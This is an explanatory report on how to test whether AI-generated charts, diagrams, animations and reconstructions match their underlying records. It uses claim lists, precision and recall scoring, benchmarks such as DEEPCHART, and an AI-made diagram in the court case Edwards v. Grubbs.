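# Measuring whether AI-generated charts, diagrams, animations and reconstructions are faithful to the facts

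## What it means for a picture to be faithful to its facts

An explanatory visual is a picture or moving image made to convey facts or show how something works, commonly a chart, diagram, infographic or animation. A reconstruction is similar, but it shows a real past event, scene or person and is built from partial evidence. AI systems now produce all of these within minutes from a written request, a spreadsheet or a long document. *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) points out that a generated chart can misrepresent its data just as a generated sentence can misdescribe its source, and that generating charts is now so easy that nobody can assume a chart matches its data.

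A chart, diagram, infographic, animation or reconstruction ought to represent a record, meaning the data, documents, measurements or testimony behind it. A bar chart of a bakery's quarterly sales shows numbers as lengths. A diagram shows parts and how they connect, such as a heat pump with arrows for the path of the refrigerant. An infographic, such as a poster about a city's water use, combines charts with text and icons. An animation adds time, as in a clip that explains why the Moon has phases. A reconstruction of a road accident might show two cars meeting at a junction, with their paths worked out from skid marks, dents and the accounts of two witnesses.

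### Drawing with code and drawing with pixels

An AI system can make such a picture by writing a program that draws it (a code-drawn visual) or by generating the pixels directly (an image-model visual).

Everyday AI products already draw visuals with code. *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's Claude models, explains that Claude builds its charts and diagrams in HTML, the language of web pages, and that users can download them as .svg or .html files. Anyone who opens such a file in a text editor can look for the values behind the bars and the instructions that place them. According to the same page, users can also copy the visual as a static image, but someone who receives only that image can't inspect the code.

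An image model doesn't produce a data table that a checker can inspect. If a bar looks too tall, the checker can only measure it and compare it with the record, which doesn't show whether the model used the wrong figure or drew the right one badly. Google DeepMind warns on its page for the image model Nano Banana 2 that infographics, annotated diagrams and pictures of complex data may be factually wrong, and advises users to "always verify data-driven outputs".

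The function y = x ln x crosses the horizontal axis at x = 1 and reaches its lowest point at x = 1/e (about 0.37), where y is about −0.37. A plotting program computes these points. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Image Synthesis*, asked Google's image model Nano Banana Pro for the same plot and got a smooth, plausible curve that missed both points. The image model did better than a program at drawing a hand pulling a spring, which the program made flat and schematic. Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBanana*, found the same trade-off when they drew statistical plots with a program and with an image model. The image model's plots were more readable and better looking but less faithful. It drew plots with few data points correctly, but its crowded plots contained wrong numbers or repeated elements.

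When there is no code to read, someone has to look at the picture, and checking thousands of pictures this way takes a great deal of human time. Researchers therefore give much of this work to a judge model, an AI model that views a picture and answers questions about it. In Lin and colleagues' test, one model turned each written description into questions, each about a single fact that the picture should show. The team discarded any question that a second model answered correctly four times out of four without seeing a picture, since such a question cannot test the picture. The judge model then answered the remaining questions from the picture, which passed only if every answer was right. The best code-writing system passed on 77.9% of pictures and the best image model on 73.4%.

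Some of those failures may be the judge's own misreadings, and a judge that does well on one visual task can still do poorly on another. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that recent models outscore people on a chart-reading test but struggle to tell whether a chart is misleading.

Drawing a picture with code makes it easier to check but doesn't make it accurate. In *Code2Figure*, Kawada, Morita and colleagues (2026) studied method figures, the diagrams in research papers that show how a technique works, and took the released research software as the record. They edited the software, sometimes changing the method and sometimes only tidying the code, and had each AI system draw the method before and after the edit. A system earned credit only if a judge model could get the right answer about the edited part from both drawings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol,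 which wrote the figure as drawing code, scored 64%, barely ahead of the company's image model GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 61%. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose to 87% under a stricter procedure that required listing every part and connection, tying each one to lines of the software, and having a reviewing model check the list before drawing. Kawada and colleagues credit the procedure for the gain, since the model and the file format stayed the same.

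### The chain from record to belief

Mackinlay (1986), in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, gave an early formal account of a correct picture as part of a project to build a program that designs charts automatically. In this account, a picture expresses a set of facts if it encodes every fact in the set and no others. Formally, a picture s expresses a set F when Encodes(s, f) holds for each f in F and for no f outside F.

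The second condition is easier to forget. Mackinlay's example is a bar chart that matches car models with the countries they come from, using a different bar length for each country. People read longer bars as more of something, so the chart implies that American cars are longer or better than the rest, although the data contain no such ranking. Mackinlay calls such extra information "potentially dangerous" because it may be false. The fault depends on how people read bars, so a definition that covered only the marks on the page would miss it.

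A visual is faithful when what it shows, and what a normal viewer takes from it, agree with the record, with nothing important left out or invented. Somebody takes data from the record and makes a picture from the data, and the viewer forms a belief from the picture. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) traces errors in charts through a similar sequence of collecting data, cleaning and shaping it, drawing it and reading the result. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits the AI system's share of the work into extracting values, reasoning from them to the quantities the chart needs, and drawing.

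Take the bakery again, and suppose that its ledger gives sales of 100, 102, 104 and 110 thousand pounds for the four quarters.

In the step from record to data, an AI system reading the ledger might miss the page for December. If December brought in 40 thousand, the chart shows 70 thousand for the last quarter, and a year of steady growth appears to end in a sharp drop. McNutt and colleagues built a similar case, in which three months of missing entries make sales for the final quarter of 2010 look low. The system might also copy all four totals correctly but miscalculate the growth rate. Both mistakes are hidden data errors, meaning that the bars match the numbers the system used but one of those numbers is wrong, and the viewer sees no sign of it. Tang and colleagues write that whether a chart is faithful to its data "cannot be observed from the chart itself".

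Suppose that the four totals are right but the vertical axis starts at 98. The first bar is 2 units high and the last is 12, so a 10% rise looks like a sixfold increase. This is misleading design, a drawing choice that gives a false impression of correct numbers. An image model can also make a cruder error at the same link by drawing a bar at the wrong height, which *IGenBench* (2026) lists among the faults that people easily overlook in generated charts.

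The last link is between the picture and what the viewer believes. Even if a chart has the right totals and an axis that starts at zero, a viewer may still believe that the bakery's new website caused the rise in sales, or that profits rose too. McNutt and colleagues accept that even a faithful presentation of reliable data can mislead, for example when a reader interprets a chart in light of an earlier one that stressed something else. The belief error is the difference between what a viewer believes after seeing a visual and what the record shows. Only some of this error counts against the picture. The chart is not at fault if one viewer has a private theory about the website. But if the chart were titled "New website lifts sales", most viewers would believe that the website caused the rise, and the chart would be unfaithful to a ledger that contains nothing about causes.

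The links also affect one another. McNutt and colleagues note that missing values may be obvious in a plot with one dot per entry but hidden in a histogram, which groups the entries into bars. The same flaw in the data can therefore be harmless or deceptive, depending on a later drawing choice.

### Truth, beauty, clarity and persuasion

A picture is faithful if it matches its record, but the record can be false or partial. If the baker keeps cash sales off the books, a perfect chart of the ledger is faithful but still wrong about the bakery. McNutt and colleagues give the example of city crime maps, which typically rely on emergency calls and police reports. Such a map may reproduce its sources exactly and still omit most financial crime. Including those crimes would change which areas look worst.

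Whether a picture is faithful also depends on which record it is compared with, so a test of faithfulness has to name the record. Kawada and colleagues had researchers check 550 human-drawn method figures, claim by claim, against both the text of the paper and the software released with it. Only 14 figures (2.5%) contradicted the text, but 173 (31.5%) contradicted the software. One figure showed a quantity being added where the software subtracts it.

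Making a figure more attractive can make it less faithful. Zhu and colleagues built a system with a step that restyles a figure's description to suit academic taste. They scored each result against a human-drawn figure, with 50 meaning a draw. The restyling step raised the score for looks from 67.4 to 72.1 but lowered the score for faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7, because it sometimes dropped technical details. Three rounds of criticism and redrawing then raised faithfulness to 45.8, still below the human figures.

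*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) scores "data fidelity" separately from aesthetics, but the source data for charts from the web are usually unavailable. Its fidelity score therefore covers what a judge can see in the chart, such as a proper zero baseline and bars in proportion to their labels. The bakery chart could get full marks because a judge without the source data might not know that December is missing.

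Clarity, which Mackinlay calls effectiveness, depends more on human eyesight than on the facts. A chart can encode car prices by the position of a mark or by its area. Both versions contain the same information, but people judge positions more accurately than areas. Clarity is separate from faithfulness, but it affects the last link because an unclear picture may be faithful in everything it shows and still leave viewers with a belief error.

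Persuasiveness is even less closely tied to faithfulness. A chart may change minds because it is accurate, and a false chart may convince nobody. Persuasion experiments measure how much people's beliefs change, but researchers must compare those beliefs with the record to tell whether they moved towards the facts.

### When leaving something out is legitimate

Every explanatory visual omits most of what its maker knows. Deliberate simplification means leaving out or merging detail so that the viewer can see what the picture is meant to show. The definition of faithfulness allows this as long as nothing important is lost, but deciding what is important is hard.

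Mackinlay used the request to decide what a chart must show. The sample request is for the prices and mileages of a set of cars, with permission to omit details about the individual cars. A scatter plot of unlabelled points satisfies this request, but it would fail without that permission because it doesn't show which car is which.

Kawada and colleagues turned this into a testing procedure. They requested each figure at four levels of detail: an overview, an overview with one central mechanism opened up, a close view of one named part, and a full account of every operation. For each level, annotators listed what the figure had to show and what it had to leave out, so a cluttered overview loses marks, as does a full account that omits operations. When they compared the human-drawn figures with the software, they did not count omissions or abstractions as contradictions. Their own system simplifies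 by merging several operations into one box and reattaching the outside arrows to that box, which hides detail without adding new parts or connections.

An omission can mislead even when the request allows it. An omission is legitimate when the picture's purpose doesn't require the missing information and a normal viewer would not draw a false conclusion from its absence. The bakery can round its sales to the nearest thousand and leave out the split between bread and cakes. But if the whole rise in the last quarter came from a branch that opened in October, a chart meant to show demand at the existing shops cannot leave that out.

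Simplifying also doesn't justify adding details. The animator of the road accident has to give each car a colour, even if neither witness remembers one. That colour is an invented detail, meaning something the visual shows that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Reconstructions can hardly avoid such details, and some matter much more than the colour of a car.

Testing follows the chain from its beginning. A checker first settles on the factual record and writes a claim list, the separate statements that the picture must get right, then examines the numbers behind a chart before how the drawing presents them. Diagrams and infographics from image models need a separate procedure because there is no program to inspect. Animations come next, because motion adds order and timing, followed by reconstructions, where the evidence has gaps. Courts have rules for both. The judge models then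 need to be checked against human judgement. Tests of what viewers come to believe belong near the end because a false belief can start at any link in the chain, and the earlier checks help show which one. The final step is to combine the measures into a verdict.

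## Fixing the record and listing what the picture must show

Before anyone looks at the picture, the checker decides which documents count as the record, breaks their contents into a list of claims, and marks how important and how certain each claim is.

### Choosing the record

"The bakery's accounts" could mean the till receipts, the ledger or the tax return, and these may not agree. A checker should name the exact document, with its version and date, so that someone else can open the same one. The choice of document can change the result, as it did when Kawada and colleagues compared method figures with both the paper and the software.

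If one document summarises another, the original is usually the better record, because the summary may already contain the mistake the test is supposed to catch. Records also change. If the baker corrects the ledger in February, a chart drawn in January is still faithful to the old version, but anyone who reuses it in March needs to check it against the corrected one.

### Writing the claims

Researchers who test AI-written text already work from lists of small claims. The FActScore measure (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines as short statements containing a single piece of information. When a sentence is half right, a checker tends to call it "partly supported", and people disagree about what "partly" means. Using smaller statements mostly avoids this problem.

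*Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) gives a model detailed rules for listing facts. Each fact must be checkable, make sense to someone who hasn't seen the original question, and not overlap with the others. The model may not add background knowledge or draw inferences. For example, "The bakery's sales rose by 10% from the first quarter to the fourth" is acceptable, but "It rose by 10%" is not, because a reader can't tell what rose.

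How finely to split statements is less settled. Under the same rules, the model keeps a statement whole when it applies to several objects, whereas *Beyond Precision* (2026) splits compound statements wherever possible. The finer split is usually better for pictures, because a drawing can easily get one part right and another wrong. If "quarterly sales were 100, 102, 104 and 110" is a single claim, one wrong bar makes the whole claim fail, and the result doesn't show which bar was wrong. Splitting it into four claims would show this. The list also needs claims about relations, such as "sales rose in every quarter", since viewers often remember the trend and forget the numbers. Much of the content of a heat pump diagram is relations, such as refrigerant flowing from the compressor to the condenser.

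FActScore gives every fact equal weight, which works poorly for pictures. A reversed arrow in the heat pump matters far more than the wrong colour on its casing. A claim is material if leaving it out or getting it wrong would change what a normal viewer concludes about the picture's subject. Whether a claim is material depends on the picture's purpose, so the casing's colour becomes material in a guide engineers use to tell two models apart.

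*DecMetrics* (2025) shows a problem with not marking which facts are material. It split claims into atomic facts and counted a claim as supported only if the source document backed every one of them. Fact-checking systems did slightly worse with the split claims because, according to the paper, splitting added inessential facts that were hard to verify. Likewise, a picture that must pass on every item can fail because of unimportant ones.

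Each claim also needs a note of how it was established (by measurement, estimate, testimony or inference) and how wide its range of uncertainty is. Suppose the heat pump's manual gives a temperature of 45 to 55 °C at some point in the circuit. A diagram labelled "about 50 °C" agrees with the manual, but "50.0 °C" implies a precision that the manual lacks. The checker should set such tolerances in advance. The list should also include gaps in the evidence. If the checker has noted that the evidence does not show which car entered the junction first, they can see that an animation showing the blue car entering first is unsupported.

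### Who writes the list, and when

The best person to write the list is someone who knows the subject and the picture's purpose but did not make the picture. The maker has already decided what to leave out of the picture and is likely to leave the same things off the list.

A model can do much of the drafting. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 AI-written answers. All but one of the claims matched the answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the model missed only 3 claims. That is a good result for splitting up text that somebody has already selected, but it doesn't show that a model can choose the right record or pick the ten facts that matter from a 200-page accident file. A person should still review which claims are included and which are marked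 as material.

Whoever writes the list should do so before seeing the picture, mainly to catch omissions. Someone who starts from the bakery chart will tend to list what it contains, such as four bars, a title and an axis, and may never write "the fourth quarter includes December". Seeing the picture first also makes it easier to read an ambiguous label generously, or to decide that a missing fact was never important. If the checker later notices a gap in the list, they should add the missing claim and mark it as a late addition.

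A claim list can't cover every unsupported detail the AI might add, so the checker also needs an inventory of what the finished picture shows, including its arrows, sizes, positions and labels, and anything its title implies. It helps if the person who writes the inventory hasn't read the record, because someone who knows the right answer may see it in an unclear drawing.

### Sorting the contents

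The checker compares every item in the inventory with the record. An item is supported if it matches the record within the tolerance set earlier, contradicted if it conflicts with the record, and invented if the record doesn't cover it. The checker then marks each claim on the claim list as shown or omitted.

Tests of AI-written text use similar labels. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model reads a claim alongside the question, a reference answer and the retrieved evidence, then labels it supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. "Non-factual" roughly matches "contradicted", and "unverifiable" roughly matches "invented". An irrelevant item in a picture might be a true detail that has nothing to do with the request. A few such details are harmless, and the claim list already keeps them from counting toward completeness.

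That paper counts only supported claims and treats the other three labels alike. For pictures, separating contradicted items from invented ones is useful because they need different repairs. The maker has to redraw an arrow that contradicts the record, but if the record doesn't cover a detail, the maker can remove it, look for evidence, or tell viewers that it is an assumption.

One mistake can appear on both lists. If the heat pump diagram shows refrigerant flowing from the condenser to the compressor, the arrow counts as contradicted and the true claim about the direction of flow counts as omitted.

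### Precision, recall and F1

The labels give two fractions. Precision is the share of the picture's contents that the record supports, and recall is the share of the claim list that the picture shows correctly. *Beyond Precision* applies the same two measures to long AI-written answers.

Suppose the claim list for the heat pump has 10 claims and the inventory of the finished diagram has 12 items. The manual supports 9 of the items, contradicts 1 and does not cover the other 2.

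Precision = supported items ÷ all items in the picture = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

The diagram shows 6 of the 10 claims. (The other 3 supported items are true details that nobody asked for, such as the position of the maker's badge.)

Recall = claims shown ÷ all claims on the list = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

F1 combines the two fractions into one number, their harmonic mean.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

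The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A diagram with a single correct arrow would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. FActScore measures precision alone, so it can't penalise a picture for showing too little.

*Beyond Precision* also weights recall by the importance of each fact. Suppose that 4 of the 10 heat pump claims are material and count three times as much as the other 6. The total weight is 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18. Any diagram that shows 6 of the 10 claims has a plain recall of 0.60. Its weighted recall is 14 ÷ 18 = 0.78 if those 6 include all 4 material claims, but 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44 if they include only 1.

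These scores depend on how the checker counts. If the checker counts the detail about the badge as five true items instead of one, precision rises from 0.75 (9 ÷ 12) to 0.81 (13 ÷ 16), although the diagram has not changed. Scores for two pictures are therefore comparable only if the checker used the same claim list and the same inventory rules. F1 also doesn't show what kind of error occurred, so the checker should report any contradicted material claim separately.

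### A diagram in *Edwards v. Grubbs*

On 10 July 2018 Jon Grubbs, an Atlanta police officer, chased Jerry Blasingame, a 65-year-old homeless man who had been taking money from a driver. Blasingame crossed a roadside guardrail. Grubbs fired his Taser into Blasingame's back, and Blasingame fell down a steep embankment and hit his head on the concrete platform of a utility box. He was left quadriplegic and died in 2023. His guardian, Keith Edwards, sued. Manins (2026) reported in *Atlanta officer must pay $21M in excessive force case, federal court rules* that the federal appeals court for the region upheld a $21 million judgment against Grubbs.

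Judge Adalberto Jordan gave the court's first opinion in *Keith Edwards v. Officer J. Grubbs* on 13 March 2026. It contains photographs of the scene and a diagram, and he disclosed in a footnote that the diagram came from generative AI. The diagram's label in FindLaw's online copy, *Edwards v. Grubbs*, is "Illustrative Diagram: 23ft 9 in Fall at 30-40° Decline".

The written text of the opinion supplies a short claim list for the geometry of the scene:

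- The distance from the guardrail to the point of impact on the utility box was about 23 feet 9 inches.
- The ground descended at about 30 to 40 degrees.
- Emergency medical staff estimated that the embankment was 30 feet long.
- Blasingame was past the guardrail and running down the embankment when the Taser hit him.

The first two claims are approximate and the third is an estimate. The exact spot where the Taser hit Blasingame is a gap in the record because no body-camera footage of the chase survived.

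The label and the list give the same angle. The word "fall" is a problem because the text gives 23 feet 9 inches as a distance between two objects and doesn't specify how it was measured. If we treat the ground as one even slope, we can use trigonometry to work out what each possible reading implies.

| If 23 ft 9 in is the... | Vertical drop | Length of slope |
|---|---|---|
| distance along the slope | 11.9 to 15.3 ft | 23.75 ft |
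| horizontal distance | 13.7 to 19.9 ft | 27.4 to 31.0 ft |
| vertical drop | 23.75 ft | 37 to 47.5 ft |

In the first row, the drop is 23.75 × sin 30° = 11.9 feet at the gentlest angle and 23.75 × sin 40° = 15.3 feet at the steepest. In the last row, the slope must be at least 23.75 ÷ sin 40° = 37 feet long, which is 7 feet more than the estimated 30. A 30-foot slope would have to descend at about 52 degrees to drop 23.75 feet. The estimate could be off by 7 feet, so the vertical reading is possible, but it conflicts with the other numbers and nothing in the text supports it.

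The right verdict on the label therefore depends on what a viewer takes "fall" to mean. If it means height, 23 feet 9 inches is contradicted. If it means the length of the path Blasingame's body took, the figure is invented, because he was already past the guardrail when he was hit and nobody measured from that spot. The label "23 ft 9 in from guardrail to utility box" would have been supported and is hardly longer.

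The height mattered to the legal argument because the court was comparing the embankment with an earlier case, *Bradley v. Benton*, in which an officer had fired a Taser at a man on top of an eight-foot wall. Jordan wrote for the majority that the steepness of the embankment mattered, and so did "a drop of about 24 feet from the point of impact". Judge Kevin Newsom, who dissented in part, objected that this was not a 24-foot drop in the ordinary sense but a very short drop, from standing to lying, followed by "a 24-foot downhill tumble". His description fits the angle better, but he too treated the distance from the guardrail as the length of the fall. He also noted that the ground rose briefly before it descended, which would make the downhill part shorter still.

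The misreading may not have changed the outcome. Even the smallest figure in the table, 11.9 feet, is higher than the wall in *Bradley*, though tumbling down a slope is different from falling off a wall. Jordan also relied on the fact that Blasingame had his back to Grubbs and could not prepare for a fall.

The evidence doesn't show that the diagram caused the majority's wording, since the judges had photographs and the measurements were in the written text. In *Example of a Proper Use of GenAI*, lawyer Michael Berman says the diagram appears to have been important and presents it as a good use of the technology, noting that nobody challenged it. Disclosure and the lack of a challenge are relevant to how a court treats a diagram, but neither shows that its label matches the measurements.

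The court replaced the opinion in *Edwards v. Grubbs* on 30 June 2026. In the new version, Jordan (2026) kept the diagram, its footnote and the "drop of about 24 feet", and Newsom kept his objection. In March, Jordan had written that Grubbs sent Blasingame "plummeting down the embankment for nearly twenty-four feet". In June, Jordan ended the sentence at "embankment", without stating a reason for the cut.

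Neither version identifies who made the diagram. Berman treats it as page 9 of an exhibit from the trial court. But Newsom cites that page for the photographs, and in the opinion the diagram comes after the last exhibit citation, with only the footnote attached. The diagram could have come from one of the parties, an expert or the court itself. This matters to a checker because the maker could explain what "fall" was supposed to mean and what information went into the request.

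### When the record is disputed

FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, but accident files and trial transcripts often do. If one witness puts a car's speed at 30 miles an hour and another at 50, an animator may be tempted to use 40, which neither witness supports.

One solution is to write the claim as testimony. "The first witness estimated 30 miles an hour" is true whichever witness is right, and a picture can show it by naming the witness on screen. This works well for one or two disputed details. When the accounts disagree throughout the event, it is better to write a claim list for each account, include the undisputed claims on both lists, and test a separate picture against each. Each side should review the list for its own account and the claims marked undisputed, since the other side could gain an advantage by marking a disputed claim that way.

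Sometimes an institution has a rule for choosing between accounts. Grubbs testified that Blasingame made a "swinging-type motion" towards him. Jordan wrote that the jury did not have to believe this, and that an appeals court reviewing such a verdict must assume the jury resolved all conflicts in favour of the side that won. A claim list for a picture of the facts as the appeals court took them would therefore leave out the swing, or include it only as Grubbs's testimony. The rule doesn't establish what happened beside the road, so a documentary maker who used the same list without explaining the rule would be presenting one side's account as settled fact.

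## Checking the numbers behind a chart

A checker can't tell from a chart alone whether the numbers behind it are right. With December missing, the bakery's chart shows quarterly sales of £100,000, £102,000, £104,000 and £70,000. A correct chart would look the same if the bakery had really sold only £70,000 worth in its last quarter, so the checker has to look at the ledger.

Even people who have a correct chart beside them miss errors in the data. In *VisCodeBench*, Nguyen, Elton and colleagues (2026) showed two experts 200 AI-drawn charts, each paired with a correct version, and asked how closely the data matched. The experts' ratings agreed only moderately with a score computed from the plotted values (correlations of 0.56 and 0.42), and both experts gave higher ratings on average than the computed score. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to errors too small to see, such as a few misplaced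 points in a dense scatter plot. Automated scores that compare the image with the request can also miss errors. According to *InsightChain* (2026), they mainly measure whether picture and text go together, so a chart with a misleading axis can score higher than one without.

### Testing each step separately

The checker can compare the AI system's monthly totals with the ledger to test extraction, redo the quarterly totals and growth rates to test calculation, and compare the plotted values with the calculated ones to test drawing.

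The calculation test should start from the numbers the system extracted. With December missing, the system calculates that sales fell by 32.7% in the last quarter, when they really rose by 5.8%. The growth rate is wrong, but 70 ÷ 104 is 0.673, which is a fall of 32.7%, so the system calculated correctly from a bad input. Someone who compared only the growth rates might waste time looking for a mistake in the formula.

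### How DEEPCHART works

The DEEPCHART benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, applies this idea on a large scale. Tang and colleagues wrote 724 chart requests based on scientific papers, the annual reports US companies file with their regulator, and market reports about start-ups. They used many of the requests with both shorter and longer versions of the same documents, making 1,482 tasks in total.

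One request is for Amazon's cash conversion cycle, roughly the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting money from customers, from 2016 to 2024. No filing contains the finished series, so the system has to find the underlying figures in several annual reports and average them over each year. It then has to work out how long Amazon holds stock, waits for customers to pay and takes to pay suppliers, and combine the three.

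For every task, an expert recorded the source values and wrote one program to compute the derived values and another to draw the chart. A second expert checked all of it. Tang and colleagues could then score each stage against these references.

The AI system also works in two stages. It first writes a program that contains the values it found and the calculations to perform. Running this program produces a file that lists source values and derived values separately. The system then reads that file and writes a second program to draw the chart.

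Tang and colleagues score both lists with F1, which combines precision and recall. A number counts as correct if its relative error, the difference divided by the true value, is at most 0.0001. For the bakery's £110,000, that allows an error of up to £11. Each number in the reference can match only one number in the system's list, so repeating a correct value does not raise the score.

The finished chart's visual score is the share of yes-or-no questions it passes. An AI model writes the questions about the reference chart, and a judge model answers them for the finished chart. The judge's answers agreed closely with people's. A program that fails to draw anything gets 0.

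### What DEEPCHART found

The table gives averages over the eight models tested on each kind of document.

| Documents given to the model | Programs that drew a chart | Visual score | F1 for source values | F1 for derived values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market reports | 78% | 0.447 | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Papers, experimental data only | 57% | 0.409 | 0.691 | 0.236 |
| Papers, data and full text | 57% | 0.412 | 0.601 | 0.208 |
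| Company filings, relevant tables only | 70% | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.249 |
| Company filings, complete | 54% | 0.269 | 0.167 | 0.139 |

On market reports, Google's Gemini 3 Pro drew a chart 98% of the time and had the best visual score, 0.743, but its F1 was only 0.197 for source values and 0.453 for derived ones. On scientific papers, the models found most of the source values but often failed to turn them into the quantities the chart needed. In one case, a model copied the data correctly but left out part of the statistical analysis.

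Every average fell when Tang and colleagues used complete filings. They ran this test on only 50 tasks because of the cost, but those tasks were similar in length and complexity to the full set of 290. Because an annual report covers two or three years, the team had removed overlapping filings. In one failure, a model assumed that data existed only for the years of the remaining filings. In another, a model was asked to chart the top-ranked entities in a market report and charted the ones the report mentioned first.

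The results show that a program can run and draw a reasonable-looking chart from poor data, but not how often this happens. The visual score and F1 measure different things, so the gap between a visual score of 0.447 and an F1 of 0.149 doesn't mean that 30% of the charts look right but are wrong. Finding that share would require counting the charts that pass the visual test and fail the data test.

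The visual questions also cover little of the data. Each chart gets 8 to 13 questions, but only 2 or 3 concern the pattern in the data, and the questions are meant to avoid exact values. A question such as "Is the last bar the tallest?" would reveal the missing December, but not a bar that showed 106 thousand pounds instead of 110 thousand.

Some of the low F1 scores may come from the scoring rules. The bakery's sales grew by 5.769% from the third quarter to the fourth. If the reference keeps the full figure and a model rounds it to 5.77%, the relative error is about 0.00013 and the answer counts as wrong. The matching procedure removes commas from large numbers, but Tang and colleagues don't mention converting units, so 5.769 might also fail to match 0.05769, the same growth written as a decimal.

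Oddly, the models also did better on the derived values in the market reports than on the source values behind them. Models rarely get the right result from wrong inputs, so they probably read some source values correctly but left them off the source list or put them on the derived list. The instructions didn't allow the lists to overlap, which leaves room for disagreement about where a number belongs.

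Tang and colleagues also tested drawing alone by giving four models data that was already extracted and calculated. The two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, had an average visual score of 0.498 when they drew with Python and 0.566 with HTML. But failed programs score 0, and HTML programs drew a chart 96% of the time, against 74% for Python. Dividing the visual score by the success rate gives about 0.68 per completed chart for Python and 0.59 for HTML. HTML therefore scored higher overall only because it produced more charts, although its per-chart average may be lower partly because it includes some harder tasks that Python failed.

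Most of these models date from late 2025 or early 2026. Tang and colleagues set them to low reasoning effort where possible, which limits how much a model reasons before answering. They also shortened documents that were too long for a model. Complete filings averaged about 707,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so some models may never have received the pages they needed. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would do with more time and a way to search the files.

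### Matching labels as well as values

DEEPCHART's matching ignores labels because models organise their data in many different ways, and a strict comparison would penalise a model for calling a quarter "Q1" instead of "first quarter". Ignoring labels has a serious drawback, as the bakery example shows.

| Sales in the data, Q1 to Q4 | What went wrong | F1 for values alone | F1 for labels with values |
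|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 104, 110 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 102, 104, 70 | December is missing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100, 102, 104 | the fourth quarter is missing | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 110, 102, 104, 100 | Q1 and Q4 are swapped | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, three of the chart's four values match the record and three of the record's four values appear in the chart, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. In the last row, every number in the ledger appears in the chart's data and F1 is 1, but the chart shows sales falling from 110 to 100 thousand pounds.

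A stricter test compares pairs of labels and values. The pair (Q4, 100) is correct only if the record has a value for Q4 and that value is within the tolerance of 100:

Precision = correct pairs ÷ all pairs in the chart's data

Recall = correct pairs ÷ all pairs in the record

After the swap, only the pairs for Q2 and Q3 are correct, so both fractions are 2 ÷ 4 and F1 is 0.5. The checker should set the labels in advance and list acceptable alternatives, so that harmless differences in wording don't lower the score.

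Swapped values do occur in practice. In *MM-ReportBench*, Lin and Tang (2026) asked AI models to write illustrated reports from business tables, then examined 200 by hand. They found false numbers in 38.5% of them, some wrong by a factor of ten and others taken from the wrong column. In 22%, a chart disagreed with the table behind it. The dates they give for running the models don't fit their list of models, so the kinds of error they found are more useful than their ranking of the models.

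Most real values need several labels. "110" in the bakery's chart means sales, in thousands of pounds, at this bakery, in the fourth quarter. *ParseBench* (2026), which tests how well software turns charts back into tables, accepts a value only if all the labels attached to it are also in the table. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, asked separate questions about a chart's structure, its text, and which value or colour belongs to which category. Before the extra training they were studying, a small image model got 78.7% of the structure questions right but only 9.6% of the matching questions. That model is far weaker than the leading ones, but its scores show that a chart can have the right layout and still match few values and colours to the right categories.

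The tolerance matters as much as the labels. In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked charts in reports that AI systems had researched on the web. They compared each number's value, quantity measured, unit, entity and period with the source cited for the chart. This checks meaning much better than DEEPCHART does, but they allowed a relative error of 10%. A chart that showed the bakery's sales as 100 thousand pounds in every quarter would hide the growth but still pass on all four values, because the largest error, 100 instead of 110, is only 9.1%.

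A sensible tolerance is less than half the smallest difference the chart needs to show. The bakery's smallest change is £2,000, so an error of less than £1,000 in each bar can't reverse the order of any two quarters. Rounded percentages may need a looser limit than amounts copied from a ledger.

Yue and colleagues also separated wrong numbers from numbers with no source. In 265 charts by OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, 60.7% of the values matched the cited source and 10.9% contradicted it. The team then searched the web for the remaining values, which confirmed 2.4% of the total, contradicted 4.5%, and turned up no evidence for the other 21.5%. An AI model read the values from the chart images, so some apparent errors may be its misreadings.

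How a test treats those unsupported values can change its result. The instructions for checking charts in *TVIR* (2026) are to count only contradictions and ignore missing evidence. By that standard, 10.9% of the values in the Deep Research charts were faulty. Counting every value the cited source did not confirm raises the figure to 39%.

### What other benchmarks can detect

Most chart benchmarks start with data already collected, so they can't catch a number misread from a report. They differ in how closely they check the steps from data to chart.

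*Text2Vis* (2025) tests AI systems on questions about data that may take several steps of reasoning. The system responds to each question with a written answer and a chart. An automated process based on language models scores whether the result is correct, whether the code runs, and how the chart looks. This process can detect a wrong final answer but can't show where the mistake began, because it has no reference for the intermediate steps.

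*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 260 tasks based on problems posted in spreadsheet and data forums. In some, the system must create a chart inside a spreadsheet, and the benchmark compares the system's table cell by cell with a correct one prepared by experts. This catches calculation errors that a judge model might miss in the picture. The chart must also take its values from spreadsheet cells, so it updates if the baker corrects a total in the spreadsheet. A chart with typed-in numbers would keep the old error.

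In *VisCodeBench*, Nguyen and colleagues modify the plotting software to save the coordinates whenever a program draws a line or a set of bars. They then compare these with the coordinates in a reference chart. This is better than reading values off an image because it records exactly what the program plotted, even when hundreds of points overlap.

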